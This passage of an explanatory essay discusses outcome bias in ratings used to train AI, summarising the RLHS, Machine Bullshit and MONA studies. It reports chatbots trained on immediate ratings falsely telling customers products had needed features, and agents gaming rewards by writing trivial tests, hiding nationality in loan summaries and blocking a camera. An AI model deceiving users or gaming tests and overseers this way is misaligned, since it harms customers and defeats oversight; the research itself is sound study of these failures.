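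To know how many ratings this takes, the team needs to know how much ratings vary. In the bypass replication, the standard deviation was 0.81 after a success and 1.47 after a failure, on a seven-point scale. The number of ratings needed for each outcome is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.81² + 1.47²) ÷ d²

where d is the smallest shift the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size.

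| Shift to detect (points) | Ratings needed for each outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 89 |
| 0.25 | 354 |
| 0.1 | About 2,200 |

The effect of a shift in ratings depends on the rule that turns ratings into weights. With weights of exp(rating/τ), a shift of 0.5 makes a lucky recording count 1.65 times as much as an unlucky one when τ is 1, and 7.4 times as much when τ is 0.25.

An audit for a half-point shift needs 178 ratings, which would take just under eight hours for one-minute clips at the 2.6 minutes per minute of video that Grana's annotators needed for numerical scores. The formula assumes independent ratings, but a small team will have to collect many from each person. The analysis then has to compare each rater's scores after successes with their scores after failures, and the result applies only to those raters.

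A third version of each clip, cut before the ending, would show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them, and raters' scores could then be corrected. In the study of parents, the correction would subtract 0.75 points from the average rating after good outcomes and add 0.86 after bad ones.

The team can't estimate this correction from its ordinary ratings. Successes are better carried out on average than failures, so subtracting the whole difference in their ratings would also remove real differences in quality. The correction may also need to differ between tasks, since the effect of outcome on ratings varied widely between cases in Baron and Hershey's first experiment.

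Detecting a shift also takes fewer ratings than measuring it well enough to correct for it. With 89 ratings for each outcome, the margin of error is about 0.35 points, so a measured shift of 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,100 ratings for each outcome.

The same audit could test whether a new instruction reduces the bias, but that takes even more ratings. To detect that the shift had fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 points, a team would need about 700 ratings in each of four groups (success and failure, with and without the instruction), or roughly 120 hours of work on one-minute clips. For most teams, cutting the videos before the ending would take less work than testing whether a warning helps.

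## When do raters judge better because they see the outcome?

Raters judge a decision better after seeing its outcome when the outcome reveals a fact that the decision-maker knew and they didn't. This matters most when they rate a system that can influence what they expect. Raters who don't see the outcome have to predict it, and a system trained on their ratings can get higher ratings by making their predictions more optimistic, without making better decisions.

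Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution and asks a store's chatbot which of three models to buy. Only the chatbot has the specifications. If the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, a false "this one has 8K" will probably score higher than a truthful "none of them do". A customer who rates the advice after unpacking the TV can judge it better, because they can check whether the TV has 8K.

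### Rating after a simulated outcome

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that these ratings depend on predictions that the chatbot can distort. Exposing people to the real consequences of bad advice would be costly and unethical, so they propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a model simulates the consequences:

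1. The user talks to the chatbot, for example about which TVs have 8K.
2. The user makes a choice, such as buying the cheapest TV or buying nothing.
3. A world model, which predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome of that choice. The TV might turn out to have only 4K.
4. The rater judges the chatbot with both the conversation and the outcome in view, and the chatbot trains on that judgment.

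Liang and colleagues define two values that a rating could measure. The foresight value is the benefit the user should expect based on their beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit to expect based on the world model's representation of the world. Both take the user's choice as given, including any effect the chatbot had on it. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way because the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation.

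Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the user's full long-term benefit as the rater sees further ahead. If each step of delay reduces a benefit's value by 10%, each extra step the rater sees cuts the largest possible error by 10%. The proof assumes a rater who responds only to the total benefit shown, so it doesn't address whether a rater would mistake lucky advice for good advice.

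### Satisfied customers with the wrong TV

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerns three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full list, in which some features are unspecified, while the user has to ask about the options. For each of the three tasks, they collected 11,000 pairs of conversations for training and validation, and kept 1,200 more examples for testing. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

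They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. True utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the user buys a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so 1 is a perfect purchase. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains a separate model to predict the ratings and then trains the chatbot to score well on it, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

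| Training method | What the rater saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | A simulated outcome as well | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | A simulated outcome as well | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Satisfaction rose while utility fell during training on immediate ratings. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. With simulated outcomes, utility rose to 0.18, still far from that of a perfect purchase.

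The simulation didn't have to be very good. Utility under PPO was 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model predicted the outcomes and 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did, both far above −0.71.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customer in the training conversations and also chose the better conversation in each pair, with no human raters. Liang and colleagues checked its choices against people's in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each, and it matched the majority every time. This is encouraging, but the check was small, and ten matches out of ten are also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

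A separate study with 200 people is better evidence. Each person shopped with the help of one of two versions of Llama-3-8B and rated it. Those who had bought something then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants then rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
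|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people couldn't tell the two chatbots apart. The ratings after the outcome could partly reflect outcome bias, since a disappointed buyer may blame an honest adviser. The difference in true utility can't, because it comes from the product list, not anyone's opinion. The setting favors hindsight, though, because these customers had no specification sheet to check the chatbot's claims against.

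In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what the same models had learned from the immediate ratings. They set up 3,600 shopping scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it, and recorded how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the product list showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
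|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before training, a "yes" from the chatbot meant a 73% chance that the list showed the feature. After training, it meant a 39% chance, barely better than the 33% a customer would have without asking. The researchers conclude that training weakened the link between the facts and the model's claims more than it confused the model about the facts.

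### Approval without outcomes

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the Google DeepMind paper whose account of approval fits blinded raters, addresses the opposite problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows it, so an agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. An overseer may not recognize the plan and may see only a good result.

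MONA breaks up the plan by rewarding each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be. Later rewards never reinforce earlier actions. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer understands well enough to approve of in advance.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same supervision within each comparison:

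- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. The ordinarily trained model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times, such as sorting a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. MONA's model scored lower on its own tests but better on a thorough hidden set.
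- **Loan decisions.** A language model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced summaries that hid nationality in their tone, with the same finances sounding worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
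- **A camera and a hole.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In the loan task, they also replaced the overseer's forecast with an outcome. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The hidden signals returned, because summaries that steered the frozen copy towards the "right" answer earned more approval.

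MONA can reduce performance, because an overseer can't approve of a good move whose point they don't see. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top Go players until after the game. In early 2025, *MONA* didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose cheating people could still usually detect and correct. The paper also shows that the method guarantees less than it may seem to, since an agent can take the first step of a harmful plan simply because that step looks good by itself.

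The method also depends on a good forecaster. In the camera task, approval came from a policy that already solved the problem properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with a forecaster trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval in the original researchers' released data. These were mostly single runs with a tiny fraction of the original training, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat. These results show that learned approval is hard to get working quickly, but not whether it stays safe once it works.

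### Do the two approaches conflict?

The advice to collect ratings in foresight and the advice to collect them in hindsight conflict less than they seem to, because each method protects against a different kind of influence. A system can distort foresight ratings by changing what the rater expects, and hindsight ratings by changing the outcome itself. Hindsight ratings can also mislead when a bad process leads to a good outcome.

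The store chatbot can change what the customer believes but not the resolution of the TV, so the outcome is a trustworthy check. Approval in advance would fail here if the overseer knew only what the customer knows, but an overseer with the product list would catch the lie without seeing the outcome. The *MONA* paper accepts that approval can fail this way. It says that the method can't stop a chatbot from flattering users, because flattery takes only a single reply, and the paper's analysis shows that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

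In the loan task, by contrast, showing raters the outcome would reward the behavior the researchers wanted to prevent. The biased data marks a decision as right when it matches the applicant's nationality, so a rater who sees the result has no reason to object to a summary that covertly includes nationality.

The disagreement is about systems that can influence both the rater and the result. *MONA* cites RLHS and argues that, for future systems more capable than people, it would be safer to approve actions in advance and deal with flattery by other means, such as better tools for raters. The experiment with the frozen copy supports the worry about simulated outcomes, but it doesn't directly test RLHS, because it scored decisions automatically against biased answers, whereas in RLHS a rater judges the conversation and the outcome together.

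RLHS has a milder version of the same weakness. In one of its examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it had the racks as promised. In this version of the method, raters learn about the product they bought but not the alternatives, so the outcome didn't reveal that a cheaper model also had the racks. A fuller version, which reveals everything, would have shown the cheaper model.

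Errors in the simulator could cause a similar problem. Liang and colleagues argue the chatbot has no incentive to distort these errors, since what it says doesn't affect them. But it could still learn to steer customers towards products the simulator overrates. Neither paper tests this. They also don't test combining the two methods, so that a system trains on one step at a time and raters see outcomes it can't influence.

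### Separating false advice from bad luck

Whether an outcome should count against an adviser depends on whether the deciding fact was available when they gave the advice. If a customer is disappointed because a TV lacks 8K, that is evidence of false advice, since the chatbot had the specification during the conversation. If the chatbot described the TV accurately and the screen failed after a month, the customer is just as disappointed, but the failure isn't evidence about the advice unless the chatbot had reason to expect it. An intermediate case is a product whose listing doesn't mention the feature. A chatbot that admits this has given good advice, even if the customer buys the product and finds that it lacks the feature.

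Comparing ratings from before and after the outcome can help show whether they changed because of luck or because the system had inflated raters' expectations. If expectations are accurate on average, luck should raise some ratings and lower others, leaving the average almost unchanged, whereas inflated expectations should make the average fall. In the study with 200 people, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell by 1.09 points, while the other chatbot's rose by 0.02. The average could also fall because raters react more strongly to failures than to successes, so comparing two systems is more informative than observing a drop in one.

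Simulation can also reduce the effect of luck, because a simulator can replay one decision many times from the same starting point. The average outcome then describes that decision and not just the adviser's usual performance. Suppose an adviser could recommend an option that satisfies 80% of customers or one that satisfies 70%, and a rater prefers whichever did better in independent simulations, choosing at random after a tie. The rater would prefer the better option 55% of the time with one simulation of each, and about 95% of the time with 100 of each.

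| Simulated outcomes for each option | How often the rater prefers the better option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | About 70% |
| 25 | About 79% |
| 100 | About 95% |

In RLHS's algorithm, the rater sees one simulated run before each rating, and its outcome may be lucky. The averaging happens across many ratings during training. Showing the rater that 80 of 100 simulated customers were satisfied would remove most of the luck before the rating, but it would take more computing.

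Averaging doesn't correct a simulator that is wrong in the same direction every time. If the simulator gives the 70% option a 90% chance of success, a rater who sees 100 simulations of each option will prefer the worse one about 98% of the time. For robot recordings, the simulator would have to predict things like friction and slipping accurately, which is much harder than looking up whether a TV has 8K.

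### When to show the outcome

A simple calculation, again an illustration and not a published result, shows how luck and the rater's knowledge trade off. A rater first estimates a decision's chance of success without seeing the outcome, with a typical error of s. After seeing the outcome, the rater puts a share b of the rating on it and the rest on the first estimate. If luck gives outcomes a standard deviation of σ and has nothing to do with the rater's error, the outcome makes the rating more accurate on average when

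s > σ × √(b ÷ (2 − b))

For a decision with an 80% chance of success, σ is 0.4. With b at 0.18, the share estimated from the bypass replication, seeing the outcome makes the rating more accurate if the rater's first estimate is typically off by more than about 13 percentage points. If the rater bases the rating entirely on the outcome, so that b is 1, the first estimate has to be typically off by more than 40 points for the outcome to help.

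An expert who watches a clear video of a robot stacking slippery bowls may well estimate the odds of success to within 13 points, and in that case should rate the attempt before seeing how it ends. A rater who can't feel the forces on a plug, or can't see a product's specifications, may be much further off, and should see the outcome unless someone can supply the missing information. Supplying the information is better because it corrects the rater's estimate without letting luck influence the rating.

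In forecasting, nobody can supply the information in advance. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models on how real events turned out, and contrasts this with using another model as the judge, which only re-examines the information the forecaster already had. One event is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, but over hundreds of forecasts luck mostly averages out.

A system's influence on the rater adds to the error in the first estimate, and training can increase that error. Recordings by human operators pose little of this risk if the engineer collects them once, since the operators weren't trying to impress a rater. The risk becomes serious when a policy trains on blind ratings, records new attempts and trains again. If every clip ends as the gripper opens over the bowl, the policy may learn movements that look promising at that moment and fail just afterwards. A team could catch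 this by showing raters the endings of a random sample in each round and checking whether this lowers the average rating more than it did in the round before.
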